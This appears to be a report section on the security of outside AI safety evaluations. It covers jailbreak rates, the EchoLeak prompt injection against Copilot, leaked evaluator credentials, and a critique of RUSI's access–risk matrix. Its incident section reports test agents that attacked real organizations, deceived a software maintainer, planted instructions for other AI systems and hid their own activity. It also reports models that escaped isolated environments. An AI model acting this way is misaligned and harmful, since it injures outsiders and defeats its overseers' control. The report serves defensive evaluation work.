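| UK AISI, GPT-5.5, hacking | OpenAI's cyber safeguards | Work by expert red-teamers | Prohibited content for every request OpenAI supplied | Universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6, hacking | Pre-launch system | Several rounds, with some attacks found within hours | An attack that works across long hacking tasks | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
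| OpenAI, Astra, hacking | Apparently the model without classifiers | OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests | The model does not refuse | 8.5% of requests |
| Gray Swan, Astra, prompt injection | Safeguards on | 15 attempts per scenario | The agent takes a harmful action | 8.5% of scenarios |

OpenAI's 8.5% is the share of jailbreak requests that Astra failed to refuse. Gray Swan's 8.5%, which matches by coincidence, is the chance that at least one of 15 prompt injections succeeds. Neither figure measures how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak.

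An attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, counted per query. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, and about an 88% chance in 1,000. An account limited to ten requests a minute can make 1,000 attempts in under two hours. Real attempts aren't independent, since the model may resist the attack every time in some scenarios and fail often in others.

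Researchers also choose different harmful questions and judge the answers differently. Wei and colleagues counted any answer on the right subject as a success, even a useless one. UK AISI sets a higher standard, but warns that its measure of compliance doesn't show whether a novice could use the information.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an attacker didn't need a Copilot account and only had to email hidden instructions to someone whose employer used the assistant. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering that person's question, it could send confidential information to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection.

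Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on June 11. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of using prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in commercial use. But Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had exploited the flaw, so the case shows only that the attack was possible.

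The flaw is relevant to evaluations because it shows what can happen when one AI system reads both confidential material and text from strangers. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that it was not a jailbreak. It also did not involve an evaluator's access, and it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

An evaluator creates the same conditions by using an AI assistant to review a developer's private documents alongside web pages or transcripts. The transcripts can contain hostile text because the model under test wrote much of them. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping untrusted text separate from trusted text and giving the assistant as little access as possible. The simplest precaution for an evaluator is to run the assistant on a network that blocks all outgoing traffic.

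### When finding bypasses is the job

When an evaluator tests safeguards, its logs will contain many dangerous requests and some dangerous answers, so the developer can't treat a successful jailbreak as a sign of an attack. The developer has to monitor what happens to the findings, whether the work stays within its agreed scope, and who is using the account.

A leaked jailbreak can do harm far beyond the evaluation. Its wording may fit in a text message, so a limit on outgoing data won't prevent the leak. An expert may need seven hours to find a jailbreak, but someone who receives the wording can use it in seconds. Until the developer blocks it, anyone with an ordinary account may be able to use it.

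With a helpful-only model, the main concern is use outside the agreed scope. If the developer has also switched off the classifiers, nothing will stop the chemist in the earlier example from asking for malware, and a log may be the only record of what she did.

The developer could reduce this risk by switching off only the chemistry classifiers and leaving the cyber classifiers on. OpenAI has disabled selected protections for UK AISI so it could test parts of the system separately, which suggests that this is practical. Evaluators who test hacking still need the cyber classifiers off. In August 2026, OpenAI confirmed that UK AISI had disabled them to measure a model's underlying ability. Such tests need tighter control over the account and the network.

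A stolen login to a helpful-only model may be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak, because the attacker doesn't have to reword every dangerous question. But the developer can end that access by closing the account, while a leaked jailbreak may work from any account.

As with model theft, Hurel and colleagues leave insiders off their list of main suspects, although an evaluator's own staff may have both the best jailbreaks and access to a model with no safeguards to bypass.

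### How deeper access reduces the effort

Each additional kind of access can remove a safeguard or make it easier to study.

| Access | What still protects the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer login | Refusals and classifiers | UK AISI's experts needed from 10 minutes to over 7 hours |
| Classifiers switched off | Refusals | GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests |
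| A view of how the safeguards reach decisions | Refusals and classifiers, but the attacker can learn from each failure | OpenAI let UK AISI read its monitors' reasoning to find weaknesses more efficiently |
| Fine-tuning | Mainly classifiers, if the training removes the refusals | Lermen and colleagues removed an open model's refusals for under $200 |
| Weights | Nothing the holder can't remove, except gaps in the model's knowledge | Davies found open models about 15 times easier to break |
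| Helpful-only version | Classifiers, if the developer leaves them on | The model has no refusals to bypass |

Feedback from the safeguards helps an attacker see which changes are working. If a lock has 20 switches and only one combination opens it, an attacker who learns only whether it opened may need to try about a million combinations. An attacker who can also see how many switches are right can test them one at a time and finish in about 20 tries. A classifier is much less orderly than this, but a score for every request can still save an attacker a lot of work. Developers should therefore give such scores only to evaluators who are testing the classifier.

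For its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, UK AISI received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance, helpful-only models and the monitors' reasoning. OpenAI also suspended some enforcement so that testers wouldn't lose their accounts for asking dangerous questions. A criminal would have none of this help and would probably need longer to find the same attack. But many criminals can try at once, and only one has to succeed.

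Hurel and colleagues rate ordinary query access as a high risk for jailbreaks and read-only access to the model's internals as a medium one. The deeper access gets the lower rating because the ratings reflect how much an attack depends on each kind of access, not how quickly it would succeed.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree in advance on how to report jailbreaks, and they recommend a deadline, in hours, for telling the developer about dangerous capabilities. Quick reports help most when the developer can act on them immediately. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate them. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI released fixes within one business day, according to Burges Salmon.

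That attack combined ordinary software flaws, which a developer can often close completely, with a hijacking of the AI agent. Jailbreaks are harder to fix permanently. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI blocked the specific attacks that UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. An old jailbreak therefore remains sensitive after it is fixed, because an attacker could use it as a starting point. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far the usual rules for disclosing software flaws suit AI safeguards.

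A reasonable agreement would let the evaluator publish that a bypass exists, what access it required and how long it took, while keeping its wording private. Wei and colleagues did something similar in 2023 when they told OpenAI and Anthropic about their findings before publishing and left out the prompts for their strongest attacks. The agreement should also set a date after which the evaluator can publish the general result without the developer's approval. Otherwise the developer could cite security to hide a weakness indefinitely.

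The agreement should include time for a retest. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but a configuration problem stopped the institute from checking whether the final version worked. Customers and regulators had to rely on OpenAI for that part of the result.

### How long the testing window should be

Hurel and colleagues also recommend limiting the time evaluators have to attack the safeguards, though someone who has already found a jailbreak will still know it when the time runs out.

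A short testing window can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose an expert tests a system for 40 hours, and finding a universal jailbreak takes 7 hours on average. If the chance of finding one is the same in every hour, the expert will fail to find one only about 0.3% of the time. If the average is 100 hours, the expert will fail 67% of the time. Forty hours of testing without a jailbreak is therefore some evidence that the safeguards have improved, but an attacker with several months could still find one.

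Several short periods of access would probably work better than one long one. The evaluator could attack the safeguards for two weeks, lose access while the developer fixes them, and return for a week of retesting. UK AISI and CAISI tested successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so repeated testing is already practical. The helpful-only login can expire earlier if the evaluator needs it only at the start, to test what the model can do without safeguards.

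### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

Unlike contracted evaluators, independent researchers with customer accounts often lack the developer's permission to attack the model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarizes a review of seven leading developers' policies, which found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Companies' terms prohibited researchers from jailbreaking systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even to look for threats to national security. Researchers who did so risked losing their accounts or facing legal action.

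Stanford HAI argues that these terms deter useful testing and proposes a safe harbor, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. Researchers who look for flaws in traditional software already have voluntary protection from companies, established rules for reporting and some legal safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter calling for similar protection.

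The argument is persuasive because a ban affects honest people most, since criminals will ignore the terms but a university may tell its staff not to run the test. The review shows that researchers had little protection in early 2025. But it looked at companies' policies and didn't count the studies that researchers abandoned, so it doesn't show how many flaws went undiscovered as a result. The people who conducted it also campaign for a safe harbor.

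Attackers could also pose as researchers to gain a safe harbor's protection. Anthropic has said that distillers used security research programs to set up fraudulent accounts, so a claim to be doing research isn't enough on its own. A developer could limit its protection to people who report what they find promptly, keep the attack's wording private and stop once they have shown that it works. It could still suspend an account while it investigates, provided that someone reviews the suspension quickly. None of this would require giving independent researchers a helpful-only model.

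Researchers with legal protection would still face technical obstacles. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more when it flags a user as potentially high risk, and a researcher who asks dangerous questions all day may well be flagged. They would then be testing a stricter model than a new attacker would face and could overstate how strong the safeguards are. A developer can exempt a contracted evaluator, but an independent researcher would need a way to register their tests, or at least to be told that the developer has changed how the model treats them.

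## Accidents, stolen credentials and models that act on their own

Besides the four threats, Hurel and colleagues list three other ways security can fail. Accidental exposure is the unintended release of sensitive material through a mistake or weak protection. For example, if an evaluator leaves a working key in a public file, someone who wants a model that answers every request may not need a jailbreak. In a credential compromise, an attacker gets an evaluator's login, for instance by phishing or from an insider. Access persistence occurs when an evaluator's access stays open after the agreed period and someone exploits it.

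Most exposures in an evaluation would be much smaller than the leak of LLaMA's weights. An evaluator might leave transcripts in an unprotected folder or mention an unreleased model's name in public. Hurel and colleagues cite a press report about an Anthropic contractor that left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning Claude. The report found no sign that anyone had misused it. RUSI presents this as an example of access persistence, but it fits accidental exposure better because nobody's permission had expired.

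In a clearer example, Jasmine Wang says OpenAI never removed her access to an executive's email. She was an employee, but a developer could just as easily forget to close an evaluator's account.

### From a leaked key to a stolen model

Suppose an honest member of the chemistry laboratory writes a script that sends test questions to the helpful-only model. She stores the API key in the script, then posts the script on a public code-sharing site along with the rest of her work.

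| What happens next | What the stranger gains | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger finds the key and it works | Answers from a model that doesn't refuse, so a safety bypass without a jailbreak | Accepting the key only from the laboratory's machines |
| The stranger sends questions day and night | Training data for a copy, so model theft by distillation | A fixed total of requests, and an alert when the subject changes |
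| The same key opens the folder with the technical summary | Knowledge for capability reconstruction | A separate key for documents |
| The same key opens the fine-tuning tool | An altered model, which becomes model manipulation if that version reaches anyone else | A separate key for fine-tuning |
| The evaluation ends but the key still works | More time for all of this | Automatic expiry |

At ten requests a minute, the stranger would take about ten and a half days to match the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026. If the key kept working for six months, the stranger could make about 2.6 million requests.

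If the developer kept the weights behind an interface, the stranger would need both the key and a way from the account to the server that holds the file. If the laboratory had its own copy, a key to its file storage would be enough to get the weights.

Attackers used stolen credentials in a similar way against ordinary business software in 2025. Hurel and colleagues describe how the attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot from the company Salesloft that many businesses had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. The tokens let Drift open those records without a password, and the attackers used them to copy large volumes of data. According to Salesloft, the attackers were mainly after more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service.

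An evaluator with several clients is in much the same position as Drift, because a thief who breaks into its systems may find logins for more than one developer. The Salesloft theft shows that attackers target trusted suppliers, but it involved no frontier model or evaluation and doesn't indicate how often evaluators' credentials are stolen.

### Reported use of Mythos Preview through a contractor

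In April 2026 a similar weakness may have exposed an unreleased model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had accessed Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it would release the model to a limited number of companies for testing.

Bloomberg's report relied on one unnamed person and on documents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg's source also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had seen no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

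One member of the group reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, to guess where the model was. SiliconANGLE describes the contractor as a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, but Futurism says only that the source claimed permission to use Anthropic's evaluation technology through a company doing contract work. It therefore isn't clear that the contractor was an independent evaluator.

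If this version of events is right, the worker probably used a valid login for something it wasn't meant for, not a stolen one. A password policy or a hardware key would not prevent that. The developer's server would have to check, for every request, whether the user is allowed to use that model, so that knowing the model's location gives no advantage.

The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Monitoring for dangerous requests would have missed this activity, though several people using one login at once might have drawn attention. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the security executive David Lindner, who thinks a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. He also claims that China must already have the model, but offers no evidence beyond the forum's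 success.

### Models that attacked real companies during tests

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI discovered that models under test had attacked real people and organizations without being asked to. RUSI's framework had largely excluded model misbehavior.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. The company found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations. All six took place in or through test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside cybersecurity evaluator. The models' task was to hack into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

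| Model | Runs | Harm to outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognized that the systems were real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials to reach more of its systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
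| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The earliest of these runs took place in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. The two organizations it reached at that point had not noticed the intrusions.

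Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its engineers invented a company name for one scenario without realizing that it matched a real domain. The instructions gave the models the simulated company's internal addresses, and in most runs the models stayed within them. In a few, they targeted the real site instead. Irregular reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs represent a rate of about one in 23,500. Both figures include many runs in which a model never encountered a real target, so they don't show how often a model would attack one that it found.

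Other developers used the same environments. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reports that OpenAI also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for letting its agents onto the internet, and that Irregular said an incident involving Meta had the same cause. Irregular argues that the disclosures all describe one underlying issue from a single scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. A critic quoted by The Record objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents.

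Irregular also thinks the incident shows little about any particular model, because the real site's security was so weak that most frontier models could have broken in. That is a reasonable point about skill, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that the systems were real while the research model stopped. However, six runs in different scenarios are too few to compare the two models fairly.

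In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' behavior. It named two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that the targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic's analysis was still under way, and METR was due to carry out an independent review.

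Anthropic suspects that flawed training contributed. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems. Anthropic's public models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating can produce this behavior, but it does not show that this happened in the runs at Irregular.

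### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. A false statement about internet access can't explain these actions, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose so that agents could download tools.

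Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are rough because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

In that effort, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions meant for other AI systems. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions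 to do so.

UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. The activity began on July 25. The security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within about an hour. General network monitoring detected the traffic; nobody had set up a monitor for the evaluation itself. The institute admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

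The test's prompts contributed. Errors in some made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, and none told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. The institute doesn't yet know when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* attributes the attack on Hugging Face to models in OpenAI's own internal test, so no outside evaluator's access was involved. Those models escaped a supposedly isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas the connection was already open in the other two cases, by mistake at Irregular and deliberately at UK AISI.

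### A new threat or a new kind of attacker?

None of the accounts from Anthropic, Irregular or UK AISI describes a loss of weights or training secrets. Anthropic ran its tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and UK AISI's agents did not attack the institute's systems. The people at risk were outside the evaluation and had not agreed to it.

The evaluators didn't need deep access to the models either. Queries with the classifiers switched off count as AL1 on the scale by Charnock and colleagues. The danger came from tools for running code, a route to the internet, and the lack of a classifier to block an attack. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. A developer that ranked evaluations by how close the evaluator came to the weights would have placed these among the safest.

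No category in RUSI's framework fits such an event well. Weaponization covers real-world harm, but by definition it involves an adversary who uses the model's abilities. Accidental exposure describes the open connection at Irregular fairly well, but UK AISI opened its connection deliberately.

One solution is to add a fifth threat, such as "unauthorized action by the model", so that the problem appears on every assessment form. But the four existing threats are defined by what happens to the developer's model or safeguards, while this one would be defined by who does it. It could also overlap with the other four. Transformer describes researchers' fear that an escaped model could copy its own weights to an outside server, which would be model theft. Anthropic says no model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape in the tests at Irregular.

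It seems better to count the model as a third kind of actor, alongside people who attack deliberately and people who make mistakes. Planners would then ask whether the model could carry out each threat. They would also have to widen the definition of weaponization to include harm to outsiders that no human intended, because adding the model as an actor would not by itself lead them to consider the victims.

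The model could instead be treated as faulty equipment, with investigators examining the system and its operators rather than asking about intent. That approach suits a misconfigured network. It is less useful for an agent that edits its earlier activity to look harmless when challenged, as the one at UK AISI did, because faulty equipment doesn't try to hide what it has done. Calling the model an actor means planning for repeated attempts, without assuming that it understood what it was doing.

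### Expiring credentials

Hurel and colleagues recommend that credentials expire automatically and that evaluators use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. They also want developers to assess an evaluator's security before granting access and to look for dormant accounts afterwards.

Setting keys to expire is easy and limits the damage from a leak. If a key lasts for a whole six-week evaluation and leaks at a random moment, it will work for another 21 days on average, long enough for about 300,000 requests at ten a minute. A key that lasts one day will allow about 7,200 on average, or none if a stranger takes a day to find it.

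Programs that use short-lived keys need a way to get new ones, and this can become the weak point. The thieves in the Salesloft case took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new key when the old one expires. A developer should therefore accept refresh tokens only from approved machines and cancel them when the evaluation ends. Multifactor authentication works well when a person logs in, but an automated test has nobody present to provide the second factor.

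Key expiry does little to stop a contractor with valid access, who can collect a new key each morning. It is also not enough when the model under test can read the key. Anthropic now asks external evaluators to keep API keys outside the test environment. A small program on another machine can add the key to each request, so the model never receives it.

### Network isolation and live monitoring

Cutting off internet access would have prevented the break-ins at Irregular and the attacks from UK AISI. Anthropic now wants cyber evaluations to run without internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. As a simple check, a program inside the environment can try to reach a harmless outside address and cancel the run if it connects.

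Isolation makes some tests less realistic. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do. Evaluators could often copy the necessary tools and web pages into the test environment beforehand. UK AISI plans finer controls over what its agents can reach and will require a reason for each decision to allow internet access. The Hugging Face case shows that isolation can fail even when everyone intends it. Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision, before testing starts.

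Evaluators should also state in the prompt what is off limits. Anthropic recommends telling the model not to use the internet rather than telling it that it has no access, because a false statement gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Evaluators should confirm that the task can be solved by permitted means, since a model with no permitted solution is more likely to look for another. These precautions take almost no effort, but they depend on the model's obedience and can't replace blocking internet access.

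Evaluators need to check invented company names before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after the test is built. Addresses ending in ".test" avoid this problem because nobody can register them on the public internet. They would look less realistic, though, so a model might realize sooner that it is being tested.

Monitoring a hacking test is difficult because the permitted behavior looks like an attack. Irregular says existing tools flag most of what models are supposed to do. In an evaluation with 10,000 runs of 300 actions each, a monitor that wrongly flagged one action in 1,000 would raise 3,000 false alarms. Checking whether an action contacts an address outside an approved list is much easier, and software can block such contact immediately. Anthropic has built a classifier that detects attempts to escape, blocks the model's command before it runs, ends the task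 and alerts a person.

### Run records

Anthropic could find its incidents within a day or so because it still had the transcripts. A commentary in SC Media argues that evaluators should also keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, the network rules actually in force, the targets, and the model and safeguards used. An evaluator that later discovered a fault could then work out which clients' runs were affected.

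The record has to include the rules actually in force as well as the intended ones. At Irregular, a form listing "no internet access" would have been wrong while the fault lasted.

Keeping records conflicts with RUSI's advice that evaluators destroy data to prevent model theft. Transcripts of a hacking test may contain working attacks and stolen passwords, as well as answers that a rival could train on. The developer could store the transcripts on its own servers while the evaluator keeps only the settings for each run, which would be little use to a thief. Both would need to keep these records for longer than the three months between Anthropic's earliest incident and its discovery.

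### Notification duties

Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require the parties to report breaches. SC Media points out that such clauses usually cover only the client's own project, so a client might never hear about a fault discovered during another client's test. It proposes that evaluators notify every client whose runs used the faulty system. This would have removed some uncertainty in the Irregular case. The Record reports that Irregular declined to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, because its investigation was continuing.

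Outsiders have no contract with the evaluator, so the developer and evaluator should agree beforehand who will notify them of an intrusion and how quickly. Anthropic took three days to do so after identifying its incidents. A company whose passwords have been taken would want to know within hours, even if the first message gave little more than the time of the intrusion and the systems involved. The evaluator must also keep run records detailed enough to identify the victim.

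The law may not fill this gap. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, says even the attack on Hugging Face would seemingly not be a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If he is right, a developer could hide a less serious break-in by an evaluator's test agent from the public without breaching those laws, and the victim's main protection would be a written duty to notify.

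## Rating a proposed evaluation with the access–risk matrix

Most precautions cost staff time or weaken a test, so a developer has to decide which ones a particular evaluation needs. RUSI designed its access–risk matrix to help with that decision. When an evaluator asks for access, the developer looks up each type of access in the request and sees which threats it contributes to. Hurel and colleagues give these ratings for the four threats, with "n/a" where they consider a threat not applicable:

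| Access type | Access level | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak or safety bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and inference | AL1–AL2 | MED | LOW | n/a | HIGH |
| Model internals (read) | AL2–AL3 | HIGH | MED | n/a | MED |
| Model internals (write) | AL2–AL3 | MED | n/a | HIGH | HIGH |
| Configuration | AL1–AL2 | n/a | n/a | LOW | MED |
| Training data | AL2–AL3 | n/a | HIGH | MED | LOW |
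| Evaluation data and results | AL1–AL2 | n/a | MED | LOW | MED |
| Environment and scaffolding | AL1–AL2 | n/a | n/a | n/a | MED |
| Compute and inference infrastructure | AL2–AL3 | MED | LOW | MED | LOW |

The full matrix has four more columns, for weaponization, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence.

### What the ratings measure

A HIGH rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and the attack would be significantly harder without it. MED means the access meaningfully helps but isn't the main mechanism. LOW means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent.

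The ratings therefore measure how much an attack depends on a type of access, not how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do. Query access is HIGH for jailbreaks because a jailbreak consists of sending text to the model, and it would stay HIGH even if safeguards blocked every attempt. This is easy to miss because Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "severity levels" and introduce the matrix as a guide to the "likelihood or severity" of each risk.

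Adding up the ratings gives totals that mean very little. Suppose HIGH counts for three points, MED for two and LOW for one. Query access, training data and compute infrastructure each score 6 points across the four threats, although a login, training records and a server room need very different protection. Hurel and colleagues name query access and evaluation data as the types with the lowest overall risk, yet across all eight columns these score 13 and 11, higher than configuration at 9 and environment access at 5.

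A developer also can't compare ratings across threats. Query access is rated HIGH for jailbreaks and read access to internals is rated HIGH for theft, even though a developer can block a jailbreak but can't recall a stolen copy of the model.

Some rows also cover very different kinds of access. The row for read access to internals has a single theft rating, HIGH, for everything from a few selected activations to the complete weights. That rating suits the weights, but a developer that shows an evaluator one layer's activations and limits how many numbers leave the server could reasonably lower it to MED.

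### One request and three attackers

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether an unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It asks for 20 business days of access to a helpful-only version of the model, the raw chain of thought, log-probabilities, a fine-tuning tool, and tools that let the model run code and use the internet.

In this example, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, which it protects to RAND's security level 3. The evaluator works from its own office, where security is at level 2, and one login gives access to everything. The fine-tuned versions run on the same servers as the version the developer plans to release.

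The matrix counts the helpful-only version, the chain of thought and the log-probabilities as query access, fine-tuning as write access, and the internet tools as environment access. Across these types of access, the highest ratings are MED for theft, LOW for reconstruction, and HIGH for both manipulation and jailbreaks. Neither the 20 days nor the choice of a helpful-only version affects these ratings, although someone with access to that version has no refusals to bypass.

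The matrix has no column for the attacker, so the approver has to add one. The illustrative ratings below show how much this evaluation would add to each attacker's chance of success, so an attacker that already has other good ways to succeed gets a lower rating.

| Threat | Matrix | Outsider at OC2 | Dishonest insider | State at OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | MED | Some. With a phished login they could collect training data for a copy | A lot. They can save the model's answers and reasoning, though they can't open the weights | Some. It gains a source of training data, but it could attack the developer for the weights anyway |
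| Capability reconstruction | LOW | Little. Answers reveal few training methods | Little. Log-probabilities may reveal the model's width, but not how the developer trained it | Little. It would learn more by recruiting an engineer |
| Model manipulation | HIGH | Some. The phished login also opens the fine-tuning tool | A lot. They can plant a backdoor in a version that runs beside the release version | Some. The tool may be a quieter way in than a break-in |
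| Jailbreak or safety bypass | HIGH | A lot. The login leads to a model that doesn't refuse | A lot. They only have to ask questions outside the agreed scope | Some. It may already have capable models without safeguards |

The insider column has the most "a lot" ratings because an insider already has the access that the others would have to steal. At ten requests a minute around the clock, an insider could make about 400,000 requests in 20 business days (28 calendar days), enough for a small distillation campaign.

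If the model under test is good at hacking, the insider may also be able to do more than the table suggests. Transformer describes a fear that a malicious insider could get a capable internal model to send its own weights to a foreign government.

The most powerful attacker gets no "a lot" ratings because the matrix rates only the risk that the evaluation adds. Suppose a state already has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from the developer, and the evaluation raises this to 55%. The evaluation adds only five percentage points, and refusing it would leave most of the danger in place. A contractor whose chance of copying the model's behavior rises from zero to 40% gains much more from the evaluation. But the state could recruit that contractor, in which case the insider column applies to the state too.

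The approver also has to consider the model itself as a possible attacker. Giving a helpful-only model hacking tasks and an open internet connection comes close to the setup in which UK AISI's agents attacked outsiders. The matrix rates environment access MED for safety bypass, because of prompt injection, and marks weaponization as not applicable.

### Changing one condition at a time

The approver can now change the request and see what each change achieves. These judgments are illustrative too.

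| Change | Risk that falls | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| No log-probabilities | Model theft, slightly, for all three attackers | Measurements of very rare answers, and attacks guided by the model's probabilities |
| Isolated fine-tuning | Model manipulation, to "little" for all three | Almost nothing, except a test of the developer's live fine-tuning service |
| On-site work | Model theft by the outsider and the insider, and the outsider's use of a stolen login | Studies with many outside volunteers, and some privacy for its own tests |
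| Closed network | Attacks by the model on outsiders, and prompt injection from the web | Tests of what the model does with live websites and services |

Removing log-probabilities achieves little in this case, because a rival could still train a copy on the answers and the raw reasoning, which are probably more useful to it. But the evaluator would lose a lot. Without them, even if it used all 400,000 requests on one question, it couldn't count on seeing an answer the model gives less than about once in 135,000 tries. It also couldn't run the attacks listed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) that use a model's probabilities to guide the search for a harmful prompt. The developer would do better to return log-probabilities only for the tokens of answers the evaluator submits.

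Isolated fine-tuning offers the best trade-off of the four. The evaluator can still test whether fine-tuning brings out hacking abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal, and a backdoor in the evaluator's copy can't harm anyone once the developer deletes that copy. Refusing fine-tuning would rule out this test, which also helps show what a thief could do with the model if the weights leaked. The matrix rating stays HIGH even with isolation, because the ratings don't take controls into account.

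Working on-site reduces some risks and increases others. A phished password is useless if the login works only inside the developer's building, and the insider can't take a hard drive of transcripts home. But the evaluator's staff spend four weeks near the developer's engineers, so the insider's rating for capability reconstruction rises from "little" to perhaps "some". The evaluator also has to run its private tests on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues expect evaluators to work more flexibly and efficiently on-site than through an interface, so some tests may improve.

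Closing the network changes only one of the ratings for the four threats, the MED for environment access under safety bypass. But given the incidents at Irregular and UK AISI, it should probably be the first change the developer asks for in a hacking test.

### Where the matrix disagrees with itself

The paper by Hurel and colleagues counts six access types in its executive summary, seven in its main text and eight in its matrix. This inconsistency does little harm. The matrix has an eighth row because it separates training data from evaluation data, which the paper's other tables combine.

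Other inconsistencies affect the ratings. Before the matrix, the paper has a simpler table of the risks that each access type could enable, and the two disagree in at least three places:

| Access type | In the simpler table | In the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Capability reconstruction is a risk, and manipulation is not listed | Reconstruction is n/a, and manipulation is LOW |
| Training and evaluation data | Access may support model theft | Theft is n/a for both |
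| Environment and scaffolding | Credential compromise is a risk | Credential compromise is n/a |

The simpler table looks right about access to the environment. RUSI lists login credentials among the things this access exposes, so credential theft must be relevant. According to the simpler table, access to training data doesn't enable theft on its own but may support an attempt to replicate the model, which fits RUSI's definition of LOW. An approver can resolve these conflicts by rating a threat at least LOW if either table includes it.

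Some of the other n/a entries are hard to explain. Access persistence is marked n/a for training data and for read access to internals, but a login to training records that nobody revoked would still work after an evaluation. These entries also conflict with Hurel and colleagues' own statement that leftover access and stolen credentials amplify threats across every type of access.

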